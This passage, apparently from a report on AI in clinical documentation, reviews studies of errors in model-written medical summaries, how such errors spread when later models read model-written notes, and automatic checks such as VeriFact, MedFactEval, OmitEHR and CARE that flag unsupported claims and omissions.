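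The closest test with language models used replies to patients instead of summaries. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafts for 18 messages, four of which researchers had given an error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these four drafts, 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct the problem adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unchanged. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

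Because the researchers in this study planted the errors, they knew exactly what the doctors should have found, unlike the researchers in the New York and Stanford studies. The task was easier in one respect, since a reply to one message is shorter than a summary of a hospital stay. But the patients were simulated, and the doctors might have been more careful with real ones.

Reviewers may miss an error because of automation bias, but also because they are short of time or never saw the correct information. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible reason for the confabulations in New York, but their residents did not know which texts a model had written. Unless they recognised the style, trust in a machine can't have been the whole explanation. They may have been reluctant to change text that looked finished, whoever had written it. Researchers could separate these causes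 by putting the same error in the same text and telling half the reviewers that a doctor wrote it.

### Links from statements to their sources

If reviewers miss errors because checking takes too long, links to the source notes should help. Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add these links after the New York study. Duke's Scout already has links that open the passages it used.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. The tasks included preparing a cancer patient's history for a treatment meeting and describing how a patient's kidney disease had changed since the last visit. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order, and none already knew the patients. When they used Scout, they had to verify their work before handing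 it in. Senior physicians then marked the results without knowing which method the participant had used.

The average time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the wait for Scout's answer. Completeness improved by 0.84 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a serious loss of accuracy unlikely. This is a better result than in New York, where the more complete versions also contained more confabulations.

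The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the links. Participants without Scout had no AI help, so Scout's search and writing could account for the whole improvement. Comparing Scout with and without links would show how much the links contribute. Participants rated their performance slightly lower when they used Scout, although the physicians who marked the work did not agree. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they haven't found themselves. This doubt could be useful if it leads them to check more, but the trial did not measure how many links they opened.

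A link can also point to the wrong evidence. The manual check of Scout's claims found that some relied on old information that newer notes contradicted. A reader who opened the link for one of these claims would see a real note that supported it. In the six-day example, a link from "apixaban on hold" would lead to the last progress note, and the reader would have no reason to look at the pharmacist's note.

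### A false diabetes record in London

An error can survive even after a reviewer notices it, as happened in one incident in London. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the incident, and Fortune saw the patient's records.

A healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked at his record together and found summaries by Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that helps family practices process incoming documents. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary did not mention it. It described chest pain and breathlessness from probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road"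 in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called this a one-off human error. He said the member of staff who reviewed the summary had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation presumably resulted from that entry.

The made-up address looks like text from a sample document, but Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions, so the cause of the false summary is unknown. The review failed because the software let the reviewer save the uncorrected version, and nobody looked at it again before it affected the patient's care. An NHS employee told Fortune that such mistakes were "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

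The patient and the nurse caught the error after it had caused only worry and a needless invitation. It was unusually easy to catch because the man knew he had neither diabetes nor heart disease. An older patient who already has several conditions might not question another one. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, and bizarre mistakes are more likely to be reported.

### How much review has to catch

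The best argument for relying on review is that the reviewer can know things that are missing from the records given to the model. A doctor who treated the patient may remember a conversation that nobody wrote down, or know that a plan changed an hour ago. In Kyoto, editing turned the weakest documents into the best ones, and most physicians in Seoul removed the invented splint. Review can also be worthwhile even if it misses some errors, because doctors make mistakes when they write summaries themselves.

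The UCSF discharge study gives a rough idea of how good review would need to be. The model's narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.82. If a reviewer adds no new errors, the share that the reviewer must remove for the edited draft to match a doctor's narrative is

1 − (1.82 ÷ 2.91) ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

For omissions alone, the same calculation gives 51%. In the simulation with patient messages, only 25% to 35% of the doctors dealt adequately with each planted error. If doctors corrected the UCSF drafts at that rate, the drafts would still contain more errors than the narratives doctors wrote themselves. In Seoul, by contrast, 83% of the physicians removed the splint.

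These figures come from different tasks, and the UCSF drafts were written by GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. A better model leaves fewer errors for reviewers to catch. In London, the model's drafts already scored better than the doctors' summaries, so even careless review might leave patients no worse off on average. But better drafts may also make reviewers less careful, because a doctor who has signed fifty good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a serious error in the next one. Subramanian and Rosner warn of this complacency, and of doctors gradually losing the skill of writing summaries themselves. None of these studies followed reviewers long enough to measure either effect.

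The strongest objection to relying on review is that reading a draft more carefully does not reveal omissions, the most common error that physicians reported at Stanford. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week has a reasonable chance of remembering what is missing. Review is therefore a useful safeguard for many discharge summaries, but a much weaker one when the doctor has just taken over.

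Chart summaries are even harder to protect through doctors' review. A doctor usually asks for one because they don't have time to read the whole record before seeing the patient, so they don't have time to check the summary against the record either.

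## What happens when models read notes that models wrote

When a doctor signs a model's draft, the text joins the patient's record, and the next model to summarise that record treats it as a source note. Any error the doctor missed now looks like an ordinary entry. If a model's discharge summary lists possible heart failure as a confirmed diagnosis, a second model can accurately repeat that diagnosis a year later. By the definitions used here, the second summary contains no unsupported claim, because the diagnosis is in one of its source notes.

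Hospitals already have the tools for models to read notes that models wrote. Epic's software drafts hospital courses, and its chart-summary tool in San Diego took discharge summaries as input. By 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical work, according to a figure cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

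Much of a model's wording can remain in a note after a doctor reviews it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on software that drafts visit notes from recorded consultations. In the 960 notes with data on editing, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 (14.9%) unchanged.

### How doctors copy errors forward

Doctors created a similar loop by copying old notes into new ones. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found that the median outpatient progress note at Oregon Health & Science University grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The share of a typical note identical to the same author's previous note on the patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

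Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. Half the words repeated earlier text about the same patient, and nearly half of that came from another author's note. They warn that a copied error can spread until nobody can correct it, because there are too many copies and no way to mark a statement as wrong.

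Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, looked for such errors in an intensive care unit. Copied text made up 42% of residents' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. One reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes from 2022 with drug charts, orders and scan reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

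Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic order missing from the plan. Another 11% were outdated statements. One note still described doctors stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, although they had since restarted it. Only outdated statements were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, so copying may not have caused most of the omissions.

Software can remove much of the repetition before a model reads the record. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that uses Epic's logs of the templates and earlier notes that each note drew on. TRACE finds matching passages of at least 50 characters, deletes the templated ones and keeps only the first copy of the others. It also removes frequently repeated blocks of text that the logs don't cover.

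TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients, an average of about 220,000 tokens per patient. Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts, such as a patient's other illnesses, from the full and shortened records. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not test summaries, where the order and emphasis of events matter more.

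In the six-day example, the progress notes of 5 and 7 March both contain the words "Apixaban on hold. Possible heart attack, cardiology to see." If TRACE has a log of the copying, it should delete these words from the later note. The latest statement about apixaban would then be the pharmacist's correct record of the restart on 6 March. Deleting copied text could do harm if a doctor had copied the line on purpose because the ward had stopped the drug again.

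A model's summary is harder to remove than copied text because it repeats old information in new words. "Blood thinner stopped after a bleed" does not match "apixaban on hold", so neither TRACE nor the Pennsylvania method would detect the repetition. A summary can also lose a qualifier such as "possible", which copying preserves.

However, model-written text does not always make records longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency notes were about 690 characters shorter when doctors used software that drafts notes from conversations. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that notes written with such software were much less likely to contain copied text. But these tools record a new conversation, whereas a saved summary of old notes mostly repeats the existing record.

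### Adding model summaries to 300 records

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci directly tested what happens when models read notes that models wrote. They had a model write the hospital course for 300 intensive care admissions in the MIMIC-III database, using the notes from each stay. They then added text to the record and had the model write the hospital course again.

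The added text was a series of summaries written by the model Qwen3.8-27B, usually about 200 words each. Each summary covered only the original notes up to that point in the stay. Together, the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the final record.

Longer records might have caused worse hospital courses regardless of who wrote the extra text, so Liu and colleagues made other versions of each record, with different text of about the same length in the same places. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) rated the accuracy of each hospital course from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the main model they tested, when added text made up half of the record.

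| Text added instead of the model's summaries | How much lower accuracy was with the summaries |
|---|---|
| Random passages copied from earlier notes | 0.47 points |
| Templated text with no facts about the patient | 0.43 points |
| Problem lists and plans copied from earlier notes | 0.37 points |
| The same problem lists and plans, reworded by Qwen | 0.35 points |

The reworded lists show that a model's writing style is not enough to cause the problem. Their effect on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the doctor's own hospital course, was within 0.07 percentage points of the effect of the copied originals. Qwen's summaries lowered the score by 0.92 points compared with the reworded lists, so the content of the summaries must have caused the decline.

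*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that models tended to drop some kinds of detail, such as medical devices, when they rewrote notes. If Qwen lost details this way, the losses had no clear effect on the hospital courses.

When summaries made up half the record, the hospital courses contained 5.4 more claims on average than with copied problem lists. The share of claims that the doctor's hospital course supported fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share that it contradicted rose by only 0.6. The experiment doesn't establish what in the summaries caused the problem, but one possible explanation is that each summary restated that day's problems and plans, so the model gave passing details more space.

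Some of the extra claims may have been true. The judge compared each hospital course with the doctor's version instead of the source notes, and doctors leave things out. The judge was told to mark down extra details only if they were implausible or contradicted the doctor's version, but it could not check them against the notes. So the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of false statements than a check against the record would have been.

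The effect was also small. Liu and colleagues report that it was about half the variation between runs of the model, so a doctor reading a single summary would not notice it. When summaries made up 10% of the record, accuracy was slightly higher than with the reworded lists. Word overlap declined more consistently. With summaries at 25% of the record, it fell in all seven models they tested, including Qwen when it read its own summaries.

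### Adding an unsupported diagnosis

The second part of the study tested what happens to a single error, which Liu and colleagues call diagnostic overcall. A model's note lists a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support and a doctor would have left out. For example, a doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, but only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model could take this to mean that the team is seriously considering a recurrence.

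For each admission, the researchers chose a diagnosis that seemed to be absent from the record. To make the control record, Qwen reworded a passage in one note without changing its meaning. It then made the altered record by adding the diagnosis to the reworded passage as something doctors had not yet ruled out. The two records were otherwise identical. An error counted as repeated if the diagnosis appeared in the hospital course written from the altered record but not in the one written from the control.

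Some of the diagnoses often occur alongside the patient's main illness, and others rarely do.

| Model that wrote the hospital course | Repeated a related diagnosis | Repeated an unrelated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% |

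For the main model, the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance. The wording of the error seemed to matter more. When Nemotron wrote the false entries instead of Qwen, the main model repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for Qwen.

The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of the hospital courses presented it as confirmed. In a sense, the models followed their instructions, which required them to preserve any uncertainty in the notes. The error was in the note, and a model given only the record has little basis for rejecting a plausible entry.

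Models also accept confidently worded false statements. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test in which researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk, and several of the nine models tested accepted it.

Overall quality scores did not reveal the added diagnoses, because one phrase barely affects the score of a whole hospital course. Liu and colleagues compared scores with and without the error 70 times and found only two statistically significant differences, both small. Chance alone would produce three or four.

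#### The clinician's check

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of hospital courses written by the main model, without knowing which came from the altered record. In 22 of the 24 pairs, the clinician and the model judge agreed on whether the error had been repeated, so the automatic count seems fairly reliable.

The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses (58%) to be genuine overcalls, and considered most of the others reasonable given the record. The search for each diagnosis used its official billing title and a list of synonyms, so it could have missed one that a doctor had recorded under another name. The 24.6% is therefore how often the model repeated an added phrase, whether or not the phrase was a mistake.

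The main model repeated 7 of the 14 genuine overcalls. The researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated cases, so this is not an error rate of 50%. The clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a repeated "possible" can still affect a patient.

### How far the results apply to hospitals

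The study is good evidence that model-written notes can affect later summaries, but poor evidence of how often they do in hospitals. Its records date from before hospitals used language models, so the only model-written text in them was the summaries the researchers added. These were artificial, and no doctor had corrected them. A doctor's review would remove some errors, but the doctor's signature might make the rest more convincing to the next reader.

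The fall in rated accuracy was clear only when added text made up a high share of the record, and it is uncertain whether such shares are realistic. The Pennsylvania figures show that repetition can make up half the text of a real record, but model-written summaries may not make up that much.

The study used open models of modest size, which the researchers ran on their own computers. Leading models in December 2026 are much stronger and might notice that no test or treatment fits the added diagnosis. But in this study, the two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records, Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated the added diagnosis most often. This may be because models that pick up more of a record also pick up more of its errors.

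The study also covered only one round. None of the added summaries drew on an earlier one, so errors had no chance to accumulate. In a real record, a repeated diagnosis leaves two mentions for the next model to find. If each mention separately had a 24.6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 0.246)² ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

With three mentions it would be 57%. The effects of the mentions may not be independent, and a later note that rules out the diagnosis could stop the process. Still, results from a single round could considerably understate the problem. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became more distorted as models reprocessed their own output, especially in more complex chains, but it mainly tested translation.

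A separate loop arises when developers train new models on model-written records. He et al. trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. Mixing in real data and filtering out poor text largely preserved the variety. In Liu's study, by contrast, only the records changed, not the models.

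### What a live test would need

To test this in a working hospital, researchers would first need to identify which text a model wrote and which parts a doctor then changed. Epic already logs where each character of a note came from, and Grattan and colleagues used those logs to separate typed, copied and templated text. Labelling model-written text would also help the doctors who read it.

For a fair comparison, the hospital could show every doctor the chart summary but save it in the record for only half of the patients, chosen at random. Doctors would get the same help at the time, so later differences would come mainly from the saved text. Discharge summaries have to stay in the record, so researchers could instead have a later model summarise each record with and without the old discharge summary. However, removing it would also remove any facts recorded nowhere else.

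Clinicians should check the later summaries against drug charts, laboratory results and orders, without knowing which version they have. A doctor's summary would be a poor standard because it may have carried over the same mistake.

The researchers would also have to follow individual errors through several rounds of summarising, preferably in patients who return to hospital often. They could not plant false diagnoses in real records, and they would have to correct any dangerous error they found, which would end the chain they wanted to study. One solution is to correct the live record and continue the experiment in a separate copy. They could use the copy to measure how far an error spreads from one summary to the next, but they would need the live record to see whether a doctor ordered a test or changed a medicine because of it.

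## Automatic checks for unsupported statements and omissions

Doctors miss some errors in the drafts they review, and these become part of the record once the summary is signed. Researchers have therefore built programs that check summaries automatically. A hospital can run them on a draft before a doctor opens it, to flag possible errors, or on finished summaries, to see whether the summarising tool is getting worse. Most of these programs use a language model to judge the summaries, so they also make mistakes.

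### VeriFact: checking each claim against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford that compares a summary with the patient's record one claim at a time.

1. **Split the text.** A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the summary as short statements that each make one claim. It does the same to the patient's notes, and the software stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
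2. **Find the evidence.** For each claim, the software searches the database by meaning and by wording. It keeps up to 50 of the most relevant facts, along with the date and type of the note each came from.
3. **Judge the claim.** Llama reads the claim next to those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". It also gives a reason.

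In one test summary, about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims as supported. It marked as unsupported a claim that doctors had put him on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, since the notes showed they had done so for a procedure. It also found no mention in the notes of vomiting, which the summary listed as a symptom.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on two hospital courses for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, one written by the patient's doctor and one by Llama. They split these into more than 13,000 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label, so few hospitals could check their summaries this way by hand.

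| Agreement on Llama's summaries | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact with the clinicians' majority | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Clinicians with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a best result of 93.2% in the final version of the study, which tried more models as judges. The final data set, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements.

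Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task, but the comparison favours the software. They compared VeriFact with a majority vote, which cancels out many individual mistakes, and compared each clinician with other individuals. Suppose there were only two labels and clinicians made mistakes independently. If each clinician were right 94% of the time, two of them would agree in

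0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887, or 88.7% of cases.

That is almost exactly the agreement on single claims, so a typical clinician might have matched the correct answer about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For whole sentences, the same reasoning gives about 92%, close to VeriFact's result.

The overall figures also depend mostly on claims that are plainly true. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that labels everything "supported" will be right 90% of the time. Clinicians rarely agreed on which claims were false. When at least one of them marked a claim in Llama's summaries as not supported, agreement was only 34%, which is about what a two-against-one split gives, because only one of the three possible pairs of clinicians agrees. This makes it hard to tell how well VeriFact does its main job of finding false statements.

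VeriFact did worse on the hospital courses that doctors wrote, where agreement was about 79% even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label. The doctors had used information that the database lacked, such as notes from other wards and conversations at the bedside. Chung and colleagues warn that agreement could fall in the same way once a doctor edits a model's draft, which is a reason to run the check before editing.

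VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so in the six-day example it could mark the outdated claim "apixaban is on hold" as supported. Presenting the facts in date order worked no better than ordering them by relevance, and Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of the timing.

### Why VeriFact cannot detect omissions

Like Stanford's error count for ChatEHR, VeriFact checks only the claims in the summary, so it can't detect facts that the summary leaves out. Suppose a draft of the six-day summary contains 20 claims, and the only false one is that the blood cultures were negative. If VeriFact worked perfectly, it would mark 19 of the 20 as supported, a score of 95%. If the developers then changed the prompt and the next draft left out the cultures, the score would rise to 100% (19 out of 19), even though the family doctor would still not know that a result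 was pending.

A check for omissions must judge which facts in the record are important enough to include, as well as whether the summary contains them. Most sentences in a record do not belong in the summary, so a check that flagged every missing fact would produce hundreds of useless alerts.

### The Wisconsin scorecard and its model judge

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a scorecard for a whole summary. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed it for summaries of several notes. Its nine items cover:

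- accuracy
- thoroughness
- usefulness to the clinician
- organisation
- clarity
- brevity
- citation of the source notes
- synthesis, meaning whether the summary connects related facts
- stigmatising language about the patient.

WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026), a press release from the university's health system, describes the scorecard's validation. Seven physicians used the scorecard on summaries of real patient records and gave more than 8,000 answers, or about 900 completed scorecards. Their scores agreed closely. Each review took about 10 minutes, so together they must have taken roughly 150 hours.

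The researchers then tested whether a language model could fill in the scorecard instead. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians, with a margin of error from 0.772 to 0.854. This measure is 1 when graders agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The model took 22 seconds per summary. According to the press release, the best judge agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

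UW Health announced on 25 November 2026 that the scorecard, its scoring rules and the judge software were available free through Epic's open-source repository. Hospitals that use other record systems can adopt them too. UW Health uses the judge to test summarising tools before clinicians get them and to monitor summaries in routine use. Epic's developers helped build and test the judge, and Epic sells some of the tools that the judge will grade. A hospital can guard against any bias by having its own physicians score a sample of the same summaries.

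The judge is well suited to comparing two tools or detecting whether summaries have become worse after a software update. It is less useful for protecting an individual patient, because an overall grade can miss a single dangerous error, as the quality scores mostly did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The thoroughness item addresses omissions, but a low mark doesn't show the doctor what is missing. The judge also has to infer what the summary should have contained.

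### MedFactEval: a clinician's list and a vote

For MedFactEval, Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians choose three key facts for each of 30 hospital stays. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary included each fact, and the majority answer was used. The models also vote on whether the summary contradicts the fact.

Seven physicians independently checked the same facts in 60 summaries, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

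kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For summaries by GPT-4o, the panel of models had a kappa of 0.81. A single physician, compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67. The models found about 65% of the key facts in GPT-4o's summaries. If the physicians found a similar share, chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.55, and the kappas would correspond to about 91% agreement for the panel and 85% for a single physician.

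This test is fairer than VeriFact's because it compared both the models and the individual physicians with a majority. The lead was much smaller for summaries by DeepSeek-R1, at 0.02, so the safer conclusion is that the panel was about as reliable as one physician. A cheaper panel of three models also met the study's standard for being no worse than a physician.

MedFactEval's main weakness is that it cannot detect the omission of a fact that nobody listed. The physicians took their key facts from the discharge summary that the patient's doctor had written, so a pending test that the doctor forgot was very unlikely to be on the list. Grolleau and colleagues classified 46 of the 90 facts as diagnoses, 36 as changes in treatment and only five as follow-up actions.

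For live use, Grolleau and colleagues propose that the clinician list a few critical facts about the patient and the models check the draft against them. This, like reviewing a draft, would work less well for a doctor who took over that morning and does not know about the blood cultures.

### OmitEHR: learning from past summaries

OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built at Stanford, learns what usually belongs in a hospital course from ones doctors have already written, so it does not need a new list for each patient.

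1. **Learn.** From GPT-5-mini's labels for past stays, a much smaller model learned to predict whether a doctor's hospital course would reflect a sentence. It uses the sentence's wording, its position and the sentences around it.
2. **Rank.** For a new stay, the small model scores every sentence in the notes. The software keeps the 100 with the highest scores, after removing exact duplicates.
3. **Compare.** A large language model checks whether the draft covers each of the 100. Any sentence that the draft does not cover becomes a possible omission.

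In the review of 25 hospital courses described earlier, the drafts did not cover 624 of the 2,500 top-ranked sentences, or about 25 per stay. For each stay, the two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten most likely omissions and ten from an all-model pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. They did not know which system had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | All-model pipeline |
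|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Stays with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from lower-ranked items. If the clinicians had seen only the top item for each stay, at least one of them would have confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's items and 52% of the all-model pipeline's. A check took less than 20 seconds on average and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which model compared the sentences with the draft. Using the same large model both to score every sentence and to make the comparison cost about six times as much.

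The clinicians' confirmations are encouraging but not conclusive. The lists contained no decoys, such as trivial sentences or facts that the summary already covered, so the study can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed any item presented as a suspected omission. Each item also came with a short explanation written by a language model, which might have influenced the clinicians. When they rejected one of OmitEHR's suggestions, it was usually because the information was not important enough.

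The study also does not show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians did not search the full notes for others. A larger test on 750 stays suggests that it missed some. The top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of the sentences labelled as belonging in the summary. The coverage check does not examine the rest, although some of them repeat facts that are in the top 100.

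#### Learning what doctors leave out

A detector trained on doctors' summaries also learns to overlook what doctors often leave out. If the summaries used to train OmitEHR often left out pending tests, as many discharge summaries do, sentences such as "blood cultures sent" would usually be labelled "not reflected". The model would learn to rank them low, and they might never reach the top 100.

The argument for this approach is that learning from thousands of stays averages out individual doctors' lapses. If most doctors mention a new blood thinner, OmitEHR can flag a draft that leaves it out, even though some doctors forget it. However, the method is unlikely to help with omissions that most doctors make.

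The clinicians could not have found this flaw in their review, because they saw only sentences that OmitEHR had ranked highly. To measure it, clinicians would have to read whole records and list the omissions without the detector.

### CARE: setting the threshold for an alert

Checks that score each sentence need a threshold for when to warn the doctor. If the threshold is too strict, the software misses errors, and if it is too loose, the software flags too many sentences. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) sets the threshold using calibration documents, a sample of summaries with known errors.

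GPT-5 first labels the hallucinations and omissions in the calibration documents. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, then rates how well the source supports each summary sentence, five times per sentence. The software averages these ratings into a score from 0 to 1, and CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below the threshold.

The risk to control is the chance that a summary contains at least one hallucination that CARE does not flag. A method called conformal risk control tells the developers how low the observed risk has to be in the calibration documents. For a risk between 0 and 1, and *n* calibration documents, the rule is

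*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed risk + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ target risk.

With 200 calibration documents and a target of 10%, the observed risk must satisfy

observed risk ≤ (0.10 × 201 − 1) ÷ 200 = 0.0955, or 9.55%.

CARE may miss a hallucination in at most 19 of the 200 documents, since 20 would be 10%. It uses the lowest threshold that meets the rule, because this flags the fewest sentences.

The added 1/(*n* + 1) accounts for the next summary, whose result is unknown. The rule counts that summary as one in which CARE misses a hallucination, and averages it with the observed results. If the new summary comes from the same mix as the calibration documents, its expected risk cannot be higher than this average. The added term matters most in small samples. With only nine documents, it equals the whole 10% target, so CARE can meet the target only if it misses no hallucinations in those documents.

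#### A different method for omissions

CARE needs two thresholds to find omissions, because it shows the doctor a sentence from the notes only if the sentence seems important enough and the summary seems not to cover it. Bedi and colleagues tried 441 combinations of these thresholds. If they had picked the combination with the best results, that combination might have looked safe by luck.

They instead used a procedure called Learn Then Test. It fixes the order of the combinations before any results are seen, starting with those that show the doctor the most sentences. It then tests each one statistically and stops at the first that fails. CARE uses the passing combination that shows the fewest sentences. The developers can then be 95% confident that the average share of omissions CARE fails to show is within the target. With a 15% target, this requires at least 19 calibration documents.

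Bedi and colleagues tested CARE with a target of 15% on five kinds of text, including the three below. Llama 3.3 wrote the summaries.

| | Transcripts of consultations | Single discharge notes | All notes from a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the source, on average | 52 | 115 | 359 |
| Summary sentences flagged as possible hallucinations | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | 12% | 13% | 13% |
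| Source sentences shown as possible omissions | 15 (29%) | 71 (62%) | 236 (66%) |
| Average share of omissions not shown | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Summaries with at least one omission not shown | 12% | 63% | 94% |

CARE met its target in every column, and its flags for hallucinations would be manageable. Its omission check is much less practical for a hospital stay, because a doctor would have to read 236 sentences, two thirds of the notes, and those sentences would still miss at least one omission in 94% of cases.

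Part of the problem is that GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in the hospital notes as important and missing from the summary, which is more than a summary a tenth as long as the notes could include. No clinician checked the labels for these stays. GPT-5 also used the doctor's own summary as a guide to what was important, so CARE may miss things that doctors habitually leave out, as OmitEHR does.

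#### Whether the alerts help doctors

In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with CARE. Without CARE, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE, 79.0% were highlighted by the clinician or shown by the software. Reviews took just over 11 minutes with or without CARE.

The second figure includes omissions that appeared on the screen even if the clinician ignored them. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automatic check of the edited summaries found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. The trial is therefore evidence that CARE can show clinicians more omissions, but not that it improves the finished summaries.

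#### Why the guarantee is an average

CARE's guarantee applies to all summaries taken together. It does not promise that the risk is below the target for each patient or each kind of stay. For example, suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients have short stays and the other 10% have long ones. If CARE misses a hallucination in 5% of the short-stay summaries and 55% of the long-stay ones, the average is

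0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

The hospital would meet a 10% target even though CARE failed for more than half of the hospital's most complicated patients. Calibrating separately for long stays would reveal the problem, but it would require enough labelled summaries of those stays.

The guarantee also depends on future summaries resembling the calibration documents. A new note template, a different group of patients or an update to the summarising model can break that assumption, and the old threshold may miss more errors than the target allows. Bedi and colleagues found that risk control became less reliable when they applied thresholds from one kind of text to another. Average risk stayed below 15% when they switched to other summarising models and recalibrated. A hospital that replaces its tool, as Stanford did with MedAgentBrief, would need to recalibrate before relying on the guarantee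 again.

### What each check misses and costs

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFact | Claims that the record does not support | All omissions, and false claims that match an error in the record | Ran on one computer with four graphics cards; no cost per summary |
| PDSQI-9 judge | Summaries that are poor overall | Single errors that barely change the grade | 22 seconds per summary |
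| MedFactEval | Missing or contradicted key facts | Any fact that no clinician listed | A physician's time to list facts, and ten model answers for each |
| OmitEHR | Omissions that resemble what doctors usually include | Unsupported claims, sentences outside the top 100, and facts that doctors habitually leave out | Under 20 seconds and $0.03–0.13 per summary |
| CARE | Both hallucinations and omissions | A limited share of each, on average | About $0.87 for a long hospital stay, plus the doctor's time to read the alerts |

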